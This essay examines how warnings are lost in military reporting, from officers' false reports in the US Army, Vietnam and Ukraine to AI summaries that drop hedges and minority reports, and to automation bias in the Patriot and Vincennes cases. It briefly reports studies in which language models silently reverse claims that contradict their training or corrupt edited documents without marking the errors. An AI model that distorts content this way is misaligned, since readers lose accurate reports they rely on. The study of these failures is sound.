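A commander can follow up six warnings but not three hundred, so a rule that every warning must reach the top would probably cause the commander to miss the real ones. *Communication In Organizations* recounts how the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied a related trade-off in the 1980s by comparing hierarchies with organizations in which several people can each decide on their own.

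### What officers admit to

The probabilities above are invented, and the true ones would be hard to measure in a real headquarters because a suppressed warning leaves little trace. But in experiments published in 1970, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser found that people were less willing to pass on bad news than good news, even to a stranger and even when they weren't to blame for it. They named this the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". Their participants had no careers at stake, so the experiments are better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is in an army.

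*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) provides the most direct evidence on an army. Wong and Gerras, both researchers at the US Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Part of the problem was lack of time. A 2002 study had found that company commanders had 256 days a year to complete 297 days of compulsory training. Admitting that a unit had skipped some of it was rarely acceptable, so officers reported that their units had completed it all.

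Most discussions began with firm denials, and examples emerged after about twenty minutes. In one nine-man squad, the brightest soldier took an online course nine times, once in each member's name. A captain said that for months his unit reported 90 percent of its vehicles as ready, although he knew they would break down if the unit was ordered to move. One brigade's report was due on Friday, so its battalions wrote theirs on Thursday and its companies wrote theirs on Wednesday, before the events they described had happened.

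Reports from war zones were also unreliable. Every contact with the enemy required a PowerPoint storyboard, and a senior officer said that people left contacts unreported to avoid the work. A colonel said that ratings of partner forces fell when an American unit arrived and rose when it was ready to leave. A superior who looked at one tour would see progress, but the next unit's first rating would erase it.

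The recipients of these reports often knew that they were wrong. Staff officers at the Pentagon told Wong and Gerras that nobody believed the compliance data, and one of them had sent in false figures himself in an earlier post. The commanders were less deceived than Downs's theory suggests. But a superior who discounts every report penalizes honest officers. If the superior reads "90 percent" as 75, an officer who truthfully reports 75 will seem to have 60, so he has to inflate his figure to be understood.

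Wong and Gerras didn't draw a random sample, so their study can't show how common each practice was. Many of their examples concern paperwork that officers thought pointless, and the same people may be more careful about ammunition or casualties, though the vehicle ratings are a worrying exception. Wong and Gerras also argue that repeatedly signing false statements makes officers stop seeing the decision to sign as a moral one, and that it is easier to tick a box falsely than to lie to a superior's face.

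### Province reports and hamlet grades in Vietnam

In 1963 the American command in Saigon relied heavily on figures from South Vietnamese province chiefs, whom President Ngo Dinh Diem had appointed. Army officers overthrew and killed Diem that November. In December, McNamara visited Saigon and told President Johnson that the countryside had probably been deteriorating since July, much faster than Washington had realized, and he blamed relying too much on distorted Vietnamese reporting. This fits the theory well, because the correction came after the chiefs no longer had to please Diem. But the coup also damaged the war effort, so the bleaker picture may partly have reflected a real decline rather than more accurate reporting.

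*No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) helps explain why such errors could last. On 6 June 1944, General Omar Bradley spent hours with only late, confused and fragmentary reports from the beaches of Normandy and feared that the landing was failing. The ground his troops held soon showed how they were doing. Vietnam had no clear front line, so an overly optimistic province report could go uncorrected for months. At a White House meeting in December 1965, McNamara conceded, "We have been too optimistic."

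The hamlet grades fit the model of step-by-step inflation much less well. From 1969 a central computer calculated them from the district advisers' answers, so officers above the district could raise a grade only by getting somebody to change the answers. Dell and Querubin found no manipulation around the cutoffs, which is consistent with this. Distortion could still enter before the adviser answered, when a frightened villager spoke to an interpreter, or after the computer calculated the grades, when officials summarized the results for Washington. Central collection also separates numbers from their local context. In his RAND study of assessment in Vietnam and Afghanistan, Ben Connable concluded that the aggregated figures were often inaccurate and misleading, according to Small Wars Journal's *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012).

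### False reports from the front in Ukraine

Reports made since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 are easier to check because outsiders can compare claimed advances with video whose location they can establish. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, does this daily.

*Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2024* (Harward, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Russian defence ministry falsely claimed that year to have captured two settlements near Siversk, in eastern Ukraine. In November the military removed the regional commander, Colonel General Gennady Anashkin. Pro-war Russian bloggers said his subordinates had sent up false reports of advances, while a ministry source called the move a planned rotation. The false claims are better established than the reason for his removal, and only bloggers reported that some of the subordinates had been under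 arrest.

A year later, false reports about the same town came to light on the Ukrainian side. Unnamed sources told Ukrainska Pravda that two brigades had reported holding positions at Siversk that had long been empty, and that the corps above them had believed it (*Commanders of 54th and 10th brigades removed after loss of Siversk*, 2025). Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, also said that commanders had long given false information about the Siversk area and that the army had taken measures against them (Censor.NET, *Measures have been taken against commanders who allowed loss of Siversk*).

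The best-known Russian case is Kupiansk. On 20 November 2025 Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, told President Vladimir Putin that Russian troops had captured the city. The Ukrainian monitoring project DeepState found that Ukraine still held most of it, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukraine denies Russia's claim to have captured key city of Kupyansk* (2025). Colonel General Sergei Kuzovlev repeated the claim to Putin later that month and received Russia's highest military honour, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin clings to phantom victories as generals feed him battlefield fiction*. Three days after the ceremony, President Volodymyr Zelensky posted a video of himself at the entrance to Kupiansk, according to Digi24's *Generalii ruși „înfrumusețează” rapoartele de pe front pentru Vladimir Putin*. Putin replied that Zelensky had filmed it a kilometre outside. Gerasimov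 reported the capture again nearly a year after his first announcement, and analysts cited in The Daily Beast's *Putin Brutally Mocked by His Own for Bogus War Briefing* say the claim was still untrue.

A source told the *Financial Times* how such a claim moves up the chain. Somebody tells a colonel that he has taken a settlement, the colonel tells a general, the general tells a lieutenant general, and the claim then reaches the General Staff and the commander-in-chief. By the time they have all reported, the source said, the troops have already withdrawn. tv3.lt's *Putinui koją kiša savi?*, which relays the interview, adds that commanders then order further attacks from places that Russian troops don't hold. This chain has five handovers, like the one in the arithmetic above, but here the first report may have been true. Officers passed the good news up at once but didn't follow it with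 news of the withdrawal. According to Ivan Filipov, a specialist on Russian propaganda, in SVT's *Expert*, the people harmed are soldiers who enter a village that their superiors have recorded as secure. He also thinks that false claims bring commanders faster promotion.

The size of an exaggeration doesn't show where in the chain of command it arose. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s top general claims over 500 km² seized in Ukraine in January* reports that Gerasimov claimed Russia had seized more than 500 square kilometres in January 2026, while the Institute for the Study of War could confirm only 265. That gap could arise if five levels of command each added 14 percent, or if subordinates reported honestly and one general nearly doubled the total.

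It is also unclear how far Putin himself is deceived. Two officials told the *Financial Times* that his regular briefings inflate Ukrainian casualties and play down Russian failures. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 22, 2025* (2025) concludes that false reports are probably shaping his view of the war. But it also notes that his public claims that week went beyond those of his generals, apparently to persuade foreign governments that Russia was bound to win. Generals who hear him exaggerate learn which reports are welcome, so his propaganda and their false reports can reinforce each other.

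### What makes the smoothing worse or milder

Putin seems to get franker reports about the economy. The same assessment contrasts the generals with the central bank's governor and the finance minister, who have publicly acknowledged falling oil revenue and exhausted reserves. One likely reason is that revenue figures are hard to hide for long. Another is that generals are expected to capture towns by a deadline, while finance officials are not.

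Punishing false reports helps only if honest reports are safer to send. Suppose a commander expects to be dismissed if he admits losing a position to the enemy. He may also be dismissed for a false report, but only if someone discovers it, so he has little to lose by sending one. Wong and Gerras therefore recommend that the US Army impose fewer requirements and that leaders accept reports of 85 percent compliance in some areas.

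Asking for evidence with each claim would counter uncertainty absorption, provided the evidence is hard to fake. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) reports at least 35 suspected AI-altered videos from June to August 2026. They typically showed soldiers raising flags in settlements Russia had not taken. Detection software flagged at least 10 with high confidence. The institute thinks some units may have used the videos to convince their superiors that they had met deadlines. A Russian source claimed that one regimental commander lost his post after his unit published such a video.

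Downs's remedy was to bypass levels and to keep redundant channels, which look wasteful but let senior officials check the official reports. Cutting five levels to three would raise the share of warnings that arrive from 33 to 51 percent, and adding a second, independent chain of five would raise it to 55. Keeping the chains independent is difficult, because two staffs that need the same general's approval will tend to leave out the same things. Russia's pro-war bloggers are more independent than two such staffs. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 27, 2026* (2026) reports that many of them denied the advances Gerasimov claimed on 27 January, and that a prominent one called his account a "beautiful report", a phrase bloggers often use for false ones. Despite their criticism, Gerasimov announced the capture of Kupiansk again months later.

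## What changes when AI writes the summaries

An AI staff system could give a commander the bypass that Downs recommended. It can summarize all of a division's patrol logs for the general, without five levels of officers in between. How much this helps depends on what the model leaves out and on who wrote the reports it reads.

Suppose a brigade commander wants to move tanks across a river tomorrow. Among several hundred recent reports, two should worry him. A patrol logged that the bridge "probably won't take anything heavy", and one informant, contradicting four others, said that the enemy had mined the far bank. The AI system has to find these reports, choose what to use from them, shorten it, merge it with other summaries and write a briefing. It can lose either warning at any of these steps.

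### Finding the reports and choosing from them

A headquarters usually has too many files for a model to read them all for each question, so search software first picks the reports that best match the question. A log entry that reads "the deck sagged under our truck" may rank too low in a search for crossing sites to be picked. If the entry is in a database that the search software isn't connected to, as the analyst's 2019 note about the site in Minab was, the software can't find it. In either case the model never receives the entry, so its summary gives no sign that anything is missing.

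Humanitarian situation reports are probably the nearest civilian equivalent of military ones, and Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, used them to measure the effect of missing input. Two DeepSeek models wrote daily reports on five disasters from social media posts, and Kumar compared 261 of these with 121 reports by aid agencies. For the three main disasters, the AI reports contained only 5 to 11 percent of the figures in the official reports of the same day. The models seem to have invented few figures, since 85 to 90 percent of those they gave also appeared in the posts. Most of the official figures weren't in the posts, so a better model couldn't have recovered them from there.

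Once the system has the right reports, the model still selects which contents to use. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested this on 1,200 clinical documents, marking 9,184 findings along with the words that showed how sure the doctor was. Three LLMs then summarized each document for the next clinician, a task quite like briefing the next shift in a headquarters. The summaries kept about half of the findings, which gives an idea of how much the model selects for the reader. This isn't an error rate, because a summary is supposed to leave things out, and many of the findings were negatives such as "no pneumonia".

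### Losing the word "probably"

Shortening did more damage to the doctors' doubts than to their findings. The ranges below cover the three models, and the last row multiplies the first two for each model:

| | Plain instruction | Instruction to preserve hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that stay in the summary | 50–55% | 59–68% |
| Of those, findings with their original certainty | 43–46% | 56–63% |
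| Of those, findings turned into definite statements | 38–42% | 24–29% |
| All findings that arrive with their original certainty | 23–24% | 33–42% |

"Possible pneumonia" typically became "pneumonia". Only about 2 percent of the retained findings became more tentative. Du and colleagues located findings by matching medical terms, so they may have counted some paraphrases as losses. They also had no human summaries for comparison, and a hurried doctor may drop hedges too.

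The style of a hedge may also affect whether a summary keeps it. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which used Japanese YouTube videos, found that compression mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones were more likely to remain. If the same is true of radio logs, a summary is more likely to drop "I wouldn't drive a tank over it" than "load capacity uncertain".

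A summary can also lose the limits of a claim. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the scientific abstracts and articles they summarized. It checked whether each text described a result as true of a whole category, put it in the present tense or turned it into a recommendation. At least one of these occurred in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. Rates for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B were 26 to 73 percentage points higher than for the originals, depending on the model and prompt. Rates for Claude models didn't differ significantly from those for the originals.

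Some of these changes are harmless in a science digest, but in a headquarters the change of tense could be the most dangerous, because it turns "the route was clear at six" into "the route is clear".

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared LLM summaries of 100 medical articles with those that specialists had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times higher in the LLM summaries. These specialists write for other specialists, so they are a tougher standard than an exhausted staff officer. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and their error rates may not hold for current ones.

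Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim, but in the clinical study, an instruction that explicitly named hedges helped all three models. The two studies used different tasks and models, but a staff would probably do better to specify what the summary must keep than to ask for accuracy in general. Minimizing the randomness of the output also cut the odds of a broad claim by 76 percent compared with a common higher setting.

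### Merging reports that disagree

The informant who reported mines faces a different problem, because four others contradict him. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) gives a similar example from news about a drug recall. One article repeated the company's claim that an impurity came from an outside supplier, and another reported that investigators had traced it to the company's own plant. An LLM's summary of the coverage mentioned the supplier but not the plant, so its readers couldn't know there was a dispute.

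Being outnumbered seems to make this worse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave models 1,000 opinions at a time on each of two public questions, and every model was worse at representing people who thought they held a minority view than at representing everyone else. Giving the majority more space is reasonable in an opinion survey but a poor rule for intelligence, where four informants may be repeating one rumour and the fifth may have watched the enemy lay the mines.

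This loss looks partly avoidable. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) considers two historical sources, one claiming 15,000 casualties and the other 1,500. Averaging them would misreport both. Prompting the model to preserve conflicts between sources produced summaries that better stated who claimed what.

### The briefing itself

The last step sets the tone and determines how much of the sourcing the commander sees. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of interviews and product reviews in about 15 percent of their summaries, for instance by playing down praise. One small model did so in 34.5 percent. These were older models, but *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 summarization models on news and found that their summaries often used framing more than human-written ones did. Neither result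 shows which way a military briefing would lean. It could lean towards what its reader wants to hear, which is a separate problem.

In Kumar's comparison, the best AI reports on one cyclone covered the expected topics as fully as the agencies' reports, scoring 0.827 against 0.821 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in all five disasters, the AI reports were less likely to state the date of their information, the issuing organization and similar details. If the date is missing, a commander who reads "bridge passable" can't tell whether somebody checked the bridge this morning or last week.

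### Summaries of summaries

Large headquarters will probably chain AI summaries together, with a battalion's summary feeding the brigade's. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, tested a much longer chain. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about renovating libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, which received the same instruction, for 100 steps. They ran the chain 100 times and tracked 26 details. On average 8.8 survived, or 34 percent, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedges had a half-life of one step, so even a short chain would remove most of them. Asking the last agent to write for a human reader restored almost nothing.

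In another of their experiments, AI summaries did not always become more confident. Ten texts on artificial sweeteners ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain, and after 100 steps nearly all of them had converged on the same moderate confidence. For a commander, this could be as bad as uniform overconfidence, because a patrol's guess and an engineer's measurement would sound equally reliable. Urgency also faded, as social media posts with strong emotional language lost more than three points on a seven-point scale of intensity.

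Minor arguments lost more of their content when they were summarized alongside others. The environmental case for building apartments kept 34 percent of its key terms when it went down the chain alone, but only 14 percent when three other arguments accompanied it. Human participants who read texts from the end of the chains found them more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered the facts less well.

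Most of the loss in such chains may come from summarizing earlier summaries rather than from keeping them short. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had six models play small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In a second, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

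Liu then let each writer see the full record of earlier rounds while keeping the 300-character limit. In the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss, though a weaker model gained less. Telling writers to cite evidence or keep a structured list changed little. The notes had failed because some rules only become visible over several rounds, and the writer had no reason to mention them based on any single round.

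A headquarters can miss slow patterns in the same way. If trucks reach a village every Thursday night, each weekly summary may reasonably omit them, and an analyst who reads only summaries will never see the pattern. Liu's result suggests that an AI system at division should write each summary from the original patrol reports instead of condensing the brigades' summaries.

AI can also introduce errors when it updates a standing document, such as a staff section's running estimate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content after 20 interactions. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the text marked them. The figure comes from editing and doesn't transfer directly to summarizing, but a section that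 let a model revise its estimate daily would reach 20 revisions in three weeks.

### Random and systematic loss

If a model passes on 70 percent of warnings and loses the rest at random, independently in each run, three runs will together catch 97 percent. If it always drops the same 20 percent and randomly loses one in eight of the others, a single run will still pass on 70 percent, but three runs will together catch just under 80 percent, and more runs can't raise the total above 80 percent.

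Much of the measured loss is systematic. The clinical summaries turned hedges into definite statements about 20 times as often as they made a finding more tentative, and Peters and Chin-Yee got stable results when they repeated their tests. The effect of the randomness setting suggests chance also plays some part.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that all 22 models it tested were less likely to summarize a document's main claim faithfully when the claim contradicted what models learn in training. The test used 940 pairs of documents that differed only in the main claim, which agreed with the models' training in one version and contradicted it in the other. The gap in faithfulness ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's failures on safety-related topics were mostly refusals, which a reader would notice.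 One version of the open model Tulu 3 silently reversed the claim in 47 percent of such cases.

This finding is limited evidence about military reporting, because most of the contradicting claims were false or offensive, and the gap nearly vanished on topics where the models had no firm answer from training. Training also gives a model no answer about whether a particular bridge is sound. The worrying case is a true report that contradicts the published consensus. In 1940, for example, French planners thought the Ardennes forest was a poor route for a large tank force, but German tanks came through it. No one has tested whether a model would soften a report like that.

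Because the loss is systematic, it is at least predictable. When Du and colleagues asked one of their models directly how certain a phrase was, it chose the correct level out of five 78 percent of the time. The model could often recognize a hedge that it would have dropped from a summary, so a staff could run a second query only for expressions of doubt.

### One AI layer against five human ones

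A chain of five officers who each pass on 80 percent of warnings delivers 33 percent of them. For comparison, assume that an AI layer passes on 70 percent:

| Path to the commander | Warnings that arrive |
|---|---|
| Five human levels | 33% |
| One AI layer that reads the field reports | 70% |
| Three human levels, then one AI layer | 36% |
| Three human levels, then a flawless AI layer | 51% |
| Five AI layers, each summarizing the one below | 17% |

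The AI layer is less reliable than any single officer here, so its whole advantage comes from skipping levels. If it reads reports that three levels of officers have already filtered, it delivers about 36 percent (0.8³ × 0.7), hardly better than the old chain. There it replaces two officers who together pass on 64 percent, so a model that passed on less than that would leave the commander less informed than before.

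The 70 percent figure is an assumption, and there seems to be no published measurement on military reports to replace it. The experiments used medical notes, scientific papers, news, online posts and games. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) lists intelligence briefings and operational reports among the documents an LLM might summarize, but that list came from asking Microsoft's Copilot and includes no measurements. Military reports often use fixed formats and standard terms for likelihood, which might help summaries keep the hedges. Summaries of hurried radio logs full of abbreviations could easily lose more hedges than summaries of a doctor's notes.

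A high pass rate for real warnings is also not enough. In the earlier example with 10 real warnings among 1,000, one layer that let through 30 percent of the false alarms sent the commander about 300 false alarms. To keep that number below ten, a single AI layer has to reject about 99 percent of false alarms. The human chain spread this filtering over five levels.

Recent models still summarize less well than careful people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse et al., 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, on material that included very long documents and sets of related articles. Readers who didn't know which was which ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66 to 90 percent of cases. They found the human summaries more informative and faithful, but rated GPT and Claude higher for coherence. OpenAI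 and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the gap may have narrowed. The human texts were also finished reference summaries, and a night-shift officer with several hundred reports to summarize would not have time to write to that standard.

The strongest argument for having AI write the summaries is that a model has no promotion to protect and no reason to hide a lost position from a general. It can also link each sentence to the original report, which would undo much of what March and Simon called uncertainty absorption, where people pass on their conclusions without the evidence behind them. But officers choose the model's instructions, and a chief of staff who wants briefings to open with progress can put that in the prompt.

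Officers also write the reports that the AI summarizes. The captain who reported 90 percent of his vehicles as ready would report the same figure to a machine, and the brigades at Siversk would still have claimed to hold empty positions. Bypassing their superiors removes only the distortion that those superiors add. It might even shift some of that distortion down the chain of command, because a company commander who knows that the division's software reads his log may start to write it with the general in mind.

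The arrangement in the table's third row is probably also the easiest to install, because brigade summaries already circulate on shared networks in standard formats. Much of the detail remains in the slides and home-made spreadsheets that CSET found in individual units. A headquarters that connects its AI system to whatever is available will tend to give it the reports that officers have already softened.

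## Why operators trust or misread what the screen shows

Even an accurate report helps only if the officer reading it on screen understands it correctly and gives it the right weight. Some military crews have fired because they believed a faulty display, while the crew of the *Vincennes* fired although the ship's computer held the right data.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, produces two kinds of error. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines an error of commission as following a machine's incorrect directions, and an error of omission as failing to act because the machine gave no alert. An officer who strikes a bakery because software labelled it an ammunition depot makes an error of commission. He makes an error of omission if he fails to check recent photographs because the software didn't warn him that the target file was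 old.

A person makes an error of omission only if they had other evidence they could have used. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot air-defence battery failed to intercept it. Ding (2024) recounts in *Machine Failing* that a timing error made the Patriot's computer track missiles less precisely the longer it ran. The crew had no practical way of spotting the missile without the computer, so this was a machine failure and hardly a case of user bias.

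Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Relying on a machine is often sensible. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of American F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from a carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Catapult launches are much alike, so the Navy knows how well the computer performs, but a staff officer seldom has a comparable record for the software he uses.

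### How many alarms are real

Suppose a radar tracks 1,000 contacts, of which 10 are hostile. The software raises an alarm for 95 percent of the hostile contacts and, by mistake, for 5 percent of the harmless ones. On average this gives:

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alarms, or about 16 percent, are real. An officer who has heard that the software is 95 percent accurate could easily believe that 95 percent of its alarms are real if he overlooks the base rate, which is the share of contacts that are hostile.

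An alarm from the same software is more likely to be real when attackers are common. If 100 of the 1,000 contacts were hostile, 68 percent of the alarms would be real. If 10 in 10,000 were hostile, fewer than 2 percent would be. An image model that searches a whole province for a few missile launchers is closer to the second case, so it needs a false-alarm rate far below 5 percent to be of much use without further checks.

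A 16 percent chance that an alarm is real can still justify acting on it. An officer who ignored every alarm would make fewer mistakes than one who acted on every alarm (10 against about 50), but he would miss all 10 attackers. Acting on every alarm is the better policy if missing an attacker is more than about five times as bad as acting on a false alarm (49.5 / 9.5). That is probably true when acting means sending soldiers to a shelter, but much less likely when it means firing a missile at something that may be an airliner.

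A second check with the same error rates would make alarms much more reliable. If an officer acted only when both checks gave an alarm, about 78 percent of those alarms would be real, although he would now miss about one attacker in ten. These figures assume that the two checks err independently, but two programs that read the same outdated database will tend to make the same errors.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

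In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In another incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by destroying the battery.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements. Ding counts three incidents among 12 because he includes the F-16. Either share is alarming, but less surprising given the base rates. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties while Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, so even a small chance of misclassifying each friendly aircraft could produce several shootdowns.

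The Tornado is a fairly clear case of an error of commission. The Patriot's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide. Operational tests had already shown that the system could make this mistake, but the Army had neither fixed it nor covered it in training, so the crew trusted the label without knowing about the fault. Ding doubts that even experienced operators would have had enough time or information to overrule the classification.

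Before the F/A-18 was lost, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before a missile was fired, but they left the computers in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he only wanted the batteries to prepare. But with the computers in automatic mode, a ready launcher would fire at once, and one did. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

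The director believed a false track, which fits the definition of automation bias. But he never decided to fire. He either didn't know or had forgotten what his order would make the machine do. More scepticism about the track would have prevented the shootdown, but a display showing "ready means fire" might have prevented it too.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, blames the Army more than the crews. After the Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army came to trust automatic mode and reduced the crews' experience and training. He had warned of such problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is the only source for this conversation, but he wrote the paper 11 years before the shootdowns, which makes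 its explanation more credible than one written afterward.

In 2002 the Army's instructions made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, and Kahn and colleagues cite a description of crews who had learned from training and past success to trust "the system without question". In at least some of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a person approved firing at the wrong target. The Army had taught the operators who gave that approval to do so quickly.

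### What the crew of the *Vincennes* saw

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a naval system that tracks aircraft and matches them with weapons. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 appeared on its radar. Four minutes later the captain decided to fire, and 290 people died. The crew had good reason to fear an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before.

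The official inquiry, the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data. According to Ding, the data showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, while the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. Their investigations also described "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit the evidence to that expectation.

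Ding puts more of the blame on the design of the display. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. If a plane went from 9,000 feet at 20 miles away to 11,000 feet at 14 miles away, an operator had to remember the earlier altitude or write it down, during a battle, to see that the plane was climbing. One explanation for the crew's mistake is that somebody read the steadily falling distance as a falling altitude.

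Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had used earlier systems of this kind on ships in the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s he argued unsuccessfully for an indicator of climb and descent. He told Ding that after RCA sent the Navy its written requirements, the Navy held one meeting of a few hours about them. A congressional audit, based on interviews from before the shootdown but released three weeks after it, also criticized the testing of Aegis. Crews in the sea trials could roughly predict when a threat would come, from where and of what type, so the trials gave little idea of how they would read the screen when surprised.

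A reconstruction by Captain Kristen Dotterway suggests another possible explanation, that the crew received data about the wrong plane. The Iranian plane's track number on the display was 4474. According to the reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the plane a different number, already entered by another American ship, and reused 4474 for a Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked for an update on 4474, the computer would have correctly reported that the Navy aircraft was descending. This would explain why several people made the same mistake.

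These two design faults would need different remedies. If somebody confused distance with altitude, Jaffe's indicator might have saved the airliner. If the track number had moved to another plane, the indicator would have shown "descending" and made the crew more certain. An alert that the number had changed would have been more useful.

Ding makes a good case that the inquiry paid too little attention to design. The inquiry's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. But this doesn't show that better software would have prevented the shootdown. Similarly, the missing indicator Jaffe describes made a misreading more likely, but that doesn't prove it caused this one. The crew's expectations may also have determined how much harm a misreading did. A crew that expected civilian traffic might have misread the same numbers but asked for another check.

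Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* as a case of bias against automation because, they write, Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. That goes further than Ding's account of the inquiry, in which the system had the correct altitude. Kahn and colleagues' own comparison of Aegis and Patriot gives friend, unknown and hostile as examples of identities the software can assign, and doesn't mention airliners. If the screen showed no "civilian" label, the crew misread or misheard a number rather than rejecting the system's advice, a mistake that people who trust the machine completely may also make.

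### Missile warnings that people doubted

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air-defence command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had fed training data into the live system, and Ding adds that a circuit in a ground station failed briefly at the same moment. The United States had begun preparing to retaliate when officers found that the radars and satellites had detected no missiles.

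In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made displays at the headquarters of the American bomber force show 2 incoming missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, but the warning sensors showed nothing. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov later explained that he doubted the warning because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

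An attack was so unlikely that any alarm was much more likely to be false than real. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and raises one false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Petrov also considered whether the five missiles on his display matched what a real attack would look like.

Unlike the Patriot crew, the American officers in 1979 and 1980 could consult a second source within minutes. While they checked, they could take reversible precautions such as starting engines. The Patriot crew had one source and about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died as a result. Differences in time and evidence may therefore explain the outcomes better than differences in scepticism.

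These episodes are also a biased sample. Every warning of a nuclear attack has been false, so every officer who doubted one turned out to be right. Nobody knows how often the same officers would have dismissed a real warning.

### The West Point experiment

Accidents can't show how often people follow wrong advice, because nobody investigates the times they follow right advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore ran an experiment for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

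Participants saw pictures of aircraft and had to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, whom the instructions described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Whether it was right was random. The main results cover AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the features themselves:

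| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated rate of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row counts only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and views on it. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The gap is statistically solid, but it rests on only 20 errors by cadets.

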